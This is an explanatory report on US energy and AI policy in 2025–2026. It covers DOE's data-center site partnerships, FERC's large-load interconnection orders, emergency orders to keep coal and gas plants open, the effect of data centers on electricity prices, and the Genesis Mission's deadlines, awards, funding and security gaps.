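On 29 July 2026, the Department of Energy announced the developers for Paducah, a former enrichment plant in western Kentucky. The department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) describes a privately funded project costing more than $100 billion. The investment company Brookfield would develop and operate a 1.8-gigawatt data center campus, and the power company NextEra would build and own the energy supply. Two local utilities would sell the electricity if Kentucky's Public Service Commission approves the agreement.

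NextEra plans 2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries. DOE said this combined capacity would exceed what the campus needs, and the surplus could go to the regional grid and help reduce prices. But batteries only store electricity, and the gas plants could generate only 0.2 gigawatts more than the campus uses at full power. If one large gas unit broke down while the campus was at full power, the campus would soon have to draw on the grid or cut its use. The benefit to other customers would depend on how often the campus used less than its maximum.

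DOE expects construction to finish in 2031, four years after its original target for operating data centers. It did not say in its announcement that building had begun. DOE had earlier announced a similar partnership at Portsmouth, a former enrichment plant in Ohio that was on the April 2025 list but not among the four sites chosen that July. Private companies, including Fermi America, which Perry co-founded, are also building outside DOE's program.

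### Wright asks FERC for a national rule

Most data centers will be on private land, where developers can wait years for a grid connection. On 23 October 2025 Wright directed FERC to begin work on a rule that would speed up connections for large loads. Secretaries rarely use this power, which lets them propose a rule and set a deadline but leaves the decision to FERC. Perry used it in 2017 to propose rules favouring coal and nuclear plants, and FERC unanimously rejected them.

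Wright wanted standard procedures for connecting new loads above 20 megawatts to the high-voltage transmission system. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Administration Tees up Major Expansion of FERC Jurisdiction Over Large-Load Interconnections* (2025), customers would pay deposits, show that their projects were ready and face penalties if they withdrew. These requirements should discourage developers from reserving capacity for data centers they may never build. Customers would also pay the full cost of the network upgrades assigned to them, though FERC could consider crediting some of that cost back over time.

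A company could apply to connect a data center and a power plant together. It could also get a faster review if it agreed to cut its power use when the grid ran short, and the studies might take only 60 days, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *DOE Invokes Rare Authority to Direct FERC to Accelerate Grid Access* (2025). Granholm's advisers had wanted to explore a similar approach, although Wright was less particular about the source of the power.

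The legal dispute was over whether FERC or the states could set the terms for connecting data centers to high-voltage transmission lines. Under the Federal Power Act, FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power, while states regulate retail sales. A data center connected to one of these lines uses the transmission system but usually buys its electricity as a retail customer. Wright argued that FERC had authority because the connection was a matter of access to transmission and directly affected wholesale prices.

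State regulators disagreed. Their national association, NARUC, told FERC that the agency had never claimed authority over how end users connect, because the law did not give it any. Utility Dive reported about 150 comments on the proposal, many of them critical. State consumer advocates feared that large customers could bypass local utilities and leave households with more of the costs. The advocates also thought Wright's deadline of 30 April 2026 was unreasonable for such a large change.

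The grid operators had more practical objections. PJM warned that putting grid operators in charge of large-load queues could lead to lawsuits and uncertainty. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the Midwest, said a national procedure could undo work that states had already started. States had approved or were considering more than 60 special tariffs for large loads.

The Edison Electric Institute, which Brouillette had led in 2024, disagreed that data centers should fund transmission upgrades directly and wanted them to pay for using the system instead. Utilities have a financial interest in this, since they earn a return on lines they finance themselves, but the institute also made the reasonable point that if an existing power plant leaves the grid to serve a data center, everyone else has less power. The data center industry's trade group supported a more uniform process because inconsistent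 rules delayed investment, but it wanted protection for existing agreements.

### What FERC decided

FERC missed Wright's deadline. It announced in April that it would act by June, and on 18 June 2026 its five commissioners voted unanimously to send separate orders to the six regional grid operators it regulates. The orders required each operator to justify its existing rules for large loads or propose changes.

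| | Wright's proposal | FERC's orders |
|---|---|---|
| Form | One national rule | Six orders, tailored to each region |
| Size of load | More than 20 megawatts | 50 megawatts or more suggested to PJM, with room for regional definitions |
| Grid costs | Large loads pay for all upgrades assigned to them | Operators must address cost shifting and make transmission costs clearer |
| Authority | FERC regulates large-load connections | FERC relies on its established authority over transmission |

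FERC had preliminarily found that the operators' rules appeared "unjust and unreasonable", the legal test for ordering changes. But the June orders did not themselves change any rules, as Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026) explains. They left out most of Texas, which has its own grid, and areas without a regional operator. They still affected 200 million people in more than 30 states, according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders All Six Regional Grid Operators*.

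Wright welcomed FERC's decision, and his deputy James Danly, a former FERC chairman, called it "an important step". The decision put federal pressure behind faster connections, but it did not extend federal authority as Wright had asked. FERC kept his proposal open, so it could still consider a broader rule later. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators did not address its concerns (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

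The dispute over state authority returned in October, when FERC rejected most of a PJM plan to cut power to large loads that had not brought matching new generation. FERC said the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). The decision was a problem for anyone who wanted data centers to bring their own power, because a grid operator's simplest way to enforce such a requirement is to disconnect those that don't comply.

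*Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) describes new proposals that five operators submitted in November. PJM (2026) proposed studying new power plants and large loads together, which it expects to take one year instead of two. It would also ask for financial commitments earlier, to remove speculative projects. Other parties have until 15 December to respond to proposals filed on the extended timetable, according to RMI, an energy research group.

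### Keeping old plants open

Faster grid connections don't help much if there is too little electricity. In July 2025 DOE published a grid reliability study that projected a hundredfold increase in the risk of outages by 2030 if 104 gigawatts of dependable capacity closed as planned and demand grew as expected. Even with no closures, it projected a 34-fold increase, so preventing closures alone would not solve the problem.

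Critics, including the Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University, objected to DOE's assumptions about new supply. DOE counted mainly projects that were already well advanced, most of them due to be finished by 2026, so it included little of what companies might build later in the decade. A forecast of shortages is less convincing if it leaves out much of the likely response to them. Shortages are still a risk, though, because new plants can face long waits for equipment and grid connections.

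Wright has also used emergency powers to keep old power plants available. In May 2025, days before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, he ordered it to stay open. He then issued a similar order for two oil and gas units at Eddystone in Pennsylvania. Each order lasts up to 90 days, and he has renewed the Campbell order repeatedly. On the same day as FERC's June 2026 decision, DOE announced that it was also keeping coal plants in Indiana open.

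These orders can provide power sooner than a new plant could, but Campbell's owner, Consumers Energy, put the net cost of keeping the plant running at $80 million by the end of September 2025. The company could recover that money from electricity customers across much of the Midwest. State officials and environmental groups disputed that there was an emergency, since the plant's closure had been planned for years and Consumers Energy had arranged replacement power.

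In September 2026 DOE announced nearly $2 billion for 31 projects in 26 states to get more out of the existing grid. PBS News' *Energy Department will spend nearly $2 billion to squeeze more electricity* (2026) reported that the projects should add more than 23 gigawatts of capacity. That is less than $90 of federal money per kilowatt, far below the cost of a new power plant, although the capacity is an estimate and the calculation excludes any money from other sources.

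### Can data centers lower electricity prices?

Wright defended data centers at an Amazon Web Services conference on 30 June 2026. He said there was "nothing wrong" with people who criticize them and that he wanted to win "hearts and minds" (Combs, 2026, *US Energy Secretary says 'there's nothing wrong' with data centre critics*). He accepted that many of the concerns were real, but thought people had exaggerated the threat to electricity, water and jobs. He urged the industry to answer its opponents.

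Wright has also claimed that data centers will bring electricity prices down. The magazine article *Energy Secretary Wright Says Data Centers Will Bring Power Prices Down* (Kyrylenko, 2026) calls this "bewildering", even though it is also critical of "green energy policies". But there is a sound argument for the claim. Much of a grid's cost is fixed, because a utility has to pay for its lines and equipment however much electricity they carry, and a new customer can share that cost.

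Suppose a grid has fixed costs of $100 million a year and sells 1,000 gigawatt-hours, so it has to charge 10 cents a kilowatt-hour to cover them. If a data center buys another 250 gigawatt-hours and needs $10 million a year of new equipment, the charge falls to 8.8 cents. If the equipment costs $50 million a year, the charge rises to 12 cents. The data center lowers the charge only if the new equipment costs less than $25 million a year.

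Some evidence supports the favourable case. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley and the consultancy Brattle found that between 2019 and 2024, states with faster growth in electricity use tended to have smaller price increases. But many of those states had spare capacity, and the next data center may need expensive new plants and lines. In Virginia, which has the largest concentration of data centers, the legislature's auditors found in 2024 that data centers were paying their share under existing rates, but that unconstrained growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, before inflation.

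The example also leaves out the price of the electricity itself. When demand grows faster than supply, all customers can pay more, even those whose use has not changed. This has already happened in PJM, where power plants are paid to be available during peak demand. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $23.1 billion of these payments, almost half the total from three auctions covering June 2025 to May 2028, to existing and expected data centers. Slow construction of power plants contributed too, and PJM says the shortfall in new generation is driving up prices. On this evidence, Wright's claim could be true in places with spare capacity but is wrong as a general description of what data centers have done so far.

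Wright says AI companies should pay for the new supply they need. Trump has asked technology companies to promise this in his Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which Wright often cites. A data center that pays for every wire it uses can still push up the price of power if it brings no new generation. The pledge also depends on regulators turning it into enforceable contracts. FERC's June orders address cost shifts between transmission customers but leave states to protect households from paying for data centers through their retail bills.

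Companies may also cancel projects after utilities have started building for them. In the example, new equipment costing $20 million a year would reduce the charge to 9.6 cents if the data center bought all 250 gigawatt-hours. If it bought only 100, everyone would pay 10.9 cents. In a rare filing with FERC in October 2026, DOE pressed PJM to track delayed, reduced and cancelled projects so that PJM could charge the customers responsible (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

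## Chris Wright and the Genesis Mission

Chris Wright, who had run the oilfield services company Liberty Energy, made the same comparison as Perry. In April 2025, when DOE listed federal sites for data centers, he called the global race for AI dominance "the next Manhattan project" and said the United States would win it. On 24 November, the day President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, Wright compared the programme to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo missions, according to the Department of Energy (2025). In the same statement, which the business news site Teknovation.biz printed, he said it would make America "the global leader in artificial intelligence".

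The comparison with the Manhattan Project is a poor guide to how the Genesis Mission works. The Manhattan Project had one goal and government funding, whereas the Genesis Mission has 33 goals, involves hundreds of universities and companies, and relies on computing that companies have promised to contribute.

### What Trump ordered

The Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) is the text of Trump's order. It mainly requires the secretary to build and run an "American Science and Security Platform", a shared system of computers, data, AI models and laboratories. Most of the secretary's duties have a deadline, counted from the day Trump signed the order.

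| Deadline | What Wright had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 (60 days) | Send the White House at least 20 scientific challenges that AI might help solve | DOE published 26 on 12 February; it is unclear when the White House received them |
| 22 February (90 days) | Identify the computers, storage and networks available | Unclear |
| 24 March (120 days) | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add data from outside DOE | Unclear |
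| 22 July (240 days) | Review which laboratories have robots that AI could direct | Unclear |
| 21 August (270 days) | Try to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge | Probably met; DOE unveiled the platform and in July promised award winners access |
| 24 November (one year), then yearly | Report to the president on progress | DOE published a fact sheet that day; it is unclear whether Wright sent the report |

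The White House had 30 days to expand Wright's list of challenges. *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026) reported the list's publication, which came within the total time allowed for Wright to prepare it and the White House to expand it. Most of the other deadlines were for inventories and plans, which DOE could have finished without publishing. Only the August deadline was for something that worked, and it required Wright to "seek to demonstrate" it if Congress had provided enough money.

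### How the platform should work

Suppose researchers want a magnet that needs less of a scarce metal. A foundation model trained on the laboratories' past measurements would predict which compounds might work. An AI agent, which is software that can plan and carry out a series of steps, would pick some candidates and have a supercomputer simulate them. A robotic laboratory would then make the most promising ones and measure their properties. The results would become new training data and help the agent choose the next candidates. DOE had proposed much the same process for FASST.

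Researchers would save time if the model ruled out bad candidates early and the robots worked without long gaps between experiments. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team* describes software that coordinates several agents at once on open and classified systems. It would connect commercial cloud computing and DOE's supercomputers to experimental and production facilities, including NNSA's.

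The first step depends on good data, which DOE still lacks in many fields. Darío Gil, the programme's director, said that "a huge amount of effort" was still needed to prepare existing datasets for AI (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). The last step will be harder in some fields than in others, because a robot can mix and test hundreds of chemical samples but can do little to speed up an experiment that has to run for years.

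### Wright, Gil and the White House

Trump made Wright responsible for the programme within DOE but allowed him to hand its daily operation to a senior political appointee. Wright chose Gil, his under secretary for science and a former director of research at IBM. Gil also oversees DOE's funding of basic physical science, so he controls both the new programme and much of the older research that competes with it for money.

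Wright sets priorities and presents the programme in public, while Gil explains how it works and argues for it in Congress. For example, the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Summit Agenda* (2026) lists Wright for the opening remarks and Gil for the technical keynote at the programme's July 2026 summit. Wright was still secretary on 1 October, when the House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Demands Answers to Overdue Oversight Requests Regarding DOE Award Terminations* (2026) warned him of consequences if he kept evading their questions.

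Neither man has authority over other departments. Trump gave general leadership of the mission to his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, who coordinates the agencies taking part. This mattered more as the programme grew from a DOE project to one involving 20 agencies.

### The first year's projects

In March 2026 DOE invited researchers to apply for $293 million in funding. It received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks, twice as many as any comparable DOE call had received, according to the department's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). In July it selected 278 projects. Universities led 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations four.

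In the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026), Wright said the response to the call showed that America's "innovation pipeline is strong" and pointed to opportunities for more investment. The response shows that scientists wanted the money, but they may have wanted it partly because other funding was hard to get. *Taking stock* (2025), a scientist's blog post, describes the year before the call as extremely disruptive and says the government funded less research than it had in many years.

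The largest of the July projects will receive $60 million over three years to use AI in designing, building and running nuclear plants. That is about a fifth of the total for all 278, so the others will average less than $1 million each. Most are therefore small trials of an idea. In October DOE chose 12 larger projects, worth $159 million together, and six more small ones. By its count, this brought the total to 297 projects at 369 institutions.

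The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the larger projects. Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a detailed computer model of its fusion machine, called a "digital twin", to try out ways of running the machine. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory will develop AI to design and operate particle accelerators. Gil said the 12 teams had already shown what AI could do in their fields and could now take the work further.

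That announcement also uses "Super Intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence," a change the administration ordered federal agencies to make in September. Several of the project titles still use "AI." Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any person, but DOE applies the new term to everything it used to call AI, so the term doesn't indicate how capable a system is.

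The list of challenges grew from 26 to 33 as other agencies joined. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists challenges in childhood cancer, the causes of chronic disease, the analysis of decades of space data, and nuclear weapons. NNSA and the Defense Department want to use AI agents to shorten the design, testing and certification of weapon components, which goes further than the simulations Perry described in 2019.

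Lux, the programme's first supercomputer, is at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. In its fact sheet, DOE praises Lux's arrival in less than a year, which is fast for a supercomputer but slower than DOE first promised. FedScoop's *Energy reveals plans for two new AI supercomputers at Oak Ridge* (2025) gave the date as early 2026, and a laboratory official later said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model* that it would be ready by July. It was still under construction that month, according to StorageReview's *AMD's Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer*, and entered the Top500 ranking of supercomputers in November.

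### A billion versions of the grid

The GridFM 2.0 team, led by Brookhaven National Laboratory, wants to simulate up to a billion electric grid scenarios in 24 hours, or about 11,600 a second. This numerical target makes the project one of the easier ones to judge.

Grid planners need so many simulations because failures can happen together. A grid with 1,000 power lines has 499,500 pairs of lines that could fail at the same time. Checking every pair under 2,000 patterns of demand and generation would take almost a billion simulations. For each one, conventional software solves a set of equations to find the voltages and the power flowing through every line. The usual way to speed this up with AI is to train a model on cases that engineers have already solved, so that it can estimate the answer without solving the equations.

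A fast estimate is only useful if it's right about the dangerous cases. These are rare, so a model's training data may include few of them. Planners could reduce the risk of error by using the AI to find the worst scenarios and then checking those with conventional software, but that would not catch a failure the AI had wrongly marked as safe. The team will need to show how many such failures the AI misses.

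DOE's November 2026 fact sheet describes what GridFM 2.0 "will" do and gives no results, so the billion scenarios are still a target. If the project succeeds, it could shorten the studies that delay grid connections for data centers and power plants, though it would not shorten the wait for transformers, turbines or permits.

### Where the money comes from

DOE has funded its awards from its own budget. Before the March call, it announced $320 million for AI projects, mostly at national laboratories (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*).

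Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee released a draft with a ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis work in three DOE offices, Wilkinson reported, close to the $455 million that Biden's White House requested for FASST. In late November Congress had still not passed a 2027 budget for the programme, and a stopgap law was keeping DOE at 2026 funding levels until 11 December.

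The White House's July figure of more than $5 billion is harder to interpret. It covers "Federal commitments" from over 15 agencies, and the announcement does not break it down by agency. AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics, gives some of the amounts:

- The Defense Department was on track to commit over $200 million from fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion from fiscal 2027.
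- DOE was providing over $250 million for research awards.
- NASA expected to contribute over $100 million over the next few years.

These add up to about $1.85 billion, which leaves more than $3 billion unexplained. Most of the $1.85 billion is Defense Department money for a fiscal year that had not yet begun. The agencies are contributing datasets and research facilities as well as grants, so some of the $5 billion may not be cash.

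Much of it does not seem to be new money either. Kratsios told a House committee that it would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, and that overall federal funding for research would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Gil has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). But if DOE's budget stays flat, any growth in its AI spending has to come out of its other programmes.

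Companies have promised another $2.5 billion, mostly in computing time, access to models and other tools. Nvidia accounts for $1 billion, AMD for $500 million and OpenAI for $200 million, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. Google and Anthropic are also contributing, although Trump ordered agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's technology. These contributions aren't equivalent to DOE's grants, because laboratories can't use computing credits to pay staff, and the credits may cost companies much less to provide than their stated value.

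Gil told Wilkinson that the programme was "limited by funding at the scale of the impact we ought to be having". He also wants Congress to write the Genesis Mission into law with support from both parties, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). Without such a law, the next president could end the programme as easily as Trump ended Biden's AI order.

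### Can AI double scientific productivity?

DOE's goal is to double the "productivity and impact" of American science and engineering within a decade, which would take growth of about 7 percent a year. In June 2026 Gil applied the goal to all of the country's research and development, which costs about a trillion dollars a year, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade*. DOE funds only a small part of that research and development.

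The administration has not settled on whether to double research productivity or total output. Productivity is the amount of useful research per dollar or per hour of work. The White House has also spoken of doubling "R&D output", which is the total amount. The difference matters when budgets are falling. If spending dropped by 10 percent, scientists would have to produce 2.2 times as much research per dollar to double their output.

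DOE has also not chosen a single measure or a starting figure. Gil's main examples of success were powerful AI models for science and progress in national security and economic development. These may be valuable, but there is no clear way to tell when they have doubled. Trump's order requires yearly reports on scientific advances, publications and prototypes. Publications would be a particularly poor measure, because AI can help people write more papers without helping them discover more.

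A better test would compare the time and cost of the same task with and without the platform. For instance, it could compare GridFM 2.0 with conventional grid studies, and the nuclear project with the usual time to license a reactor. This would show where AI had helped, though it would not prove that all of American science had doubled its productivity.

In *The Genesis Mission and the Future of AI-Enabled Research*, analysts at the think tank BISI thought it highly likely that the first AI-driven experiments would begin to make discoveries or solve optimisation problems within 3 to 12 months. Critics told Axios that the administration's research goals were hard to reconcile with its cuts to science agencies. The critics have a good point, because AI models need new experiments to learn from and trained people to check their predictions.

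Gil answers that Genesis is a "decade-long endeavor" that needs more investment. He has also made larger promises, including that AI will speed up research a hundredfold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). One year is too short to judge a ten-year goal. Still, the achievements at the top of DOE's anniversary fact sheet are projects started, contributions promised and a computer installed, which are inputs to the programme rather than scientific results.

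### Dependence on companies and access to data

Companies donate to the programme and also build its computers. Oak Ridge describes Lux as a "co-investment" with AMD. Nvidia is working with DOE on two machines at Argonne, Equinox with 10,000 Nvidia AI chips and Solstice with 100,000, according to the company's *Powering the Next American Century*. DOE gets modern equipment sooner this way than it could by waiting for Congress. But researchers may design their work around one company's chips or models and then have to pay whatever it charges when the free credits run out.

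The research teams also include many companies. DOE required applicants for the larger awards to have a private partner, and 157 companies are taking part in the July projects, compared with 142 universities. Companies lead few of the projects, however.

BISI's analysts saw a realistic possibility that smaller research institutions would have unequal access. DOE has taken some steps to prevent this by giving most of the July awards to university-led teams and opening its consortium of partners to universities. The consortium had about 70 members by November. A university without an award or consortium membership could still struggle to compete with one that has free access to the best models and supercomputers.

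Some of the most useful records are private. The Department of Veterans Affairs plans to combine health records and genetic data with DOE's supercomputers to detect disease earlier. This could help many patients, but the veterans' records need protection from companies and researchers who have no reason to see them. Trump told Wright to set strict rules for access to data and policies on who owns inventions from AI-directed experiments.

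### Security rules and the dangers of AI

Trump's order is much more detailed about security than about the safety of AI. It requires Wright to vet the platform's users, protect classified and private information, follow export controls and check the supply chain for security risks. The House passed a defence bill in July 2026 that would go further by barring certain foreign nationals from non-public areas of the laboratories, AIP reported. The Senate still had to consider the bill. Such a ban could protect secrets, but it could also keep out scientists the programme needs.

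These rules mainly aim to keep unauthorised people out. The order does not require DOE to test its new models for dangerous abilities, as Biden's order required for AI models in general, or to check whether agents behave as their users intend. These omissions are serious because the programme plans to connect agents to biological data, robotic laboratories and weapons design. DOE's general AI policies and NNSA's experience of testing models could fill some of the gap, but Trump did not require DOE to draw on either as a condition of running the platform.

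Wright did not mention dangers from AI when he launched the program or announced its first projects. People rarely discuss risks on such occasions, so this is weak evidence of his views on them or on the 2026 calls to slow AI development. When he answered critics of data centers in June 2026, he discussed electricity, water and jobs. Gil took a similar approach that month, telling an Amazon Web Services audience that the industry had "not done a wonderful job telling the AI story" and should talk more about the problems AI could solve.
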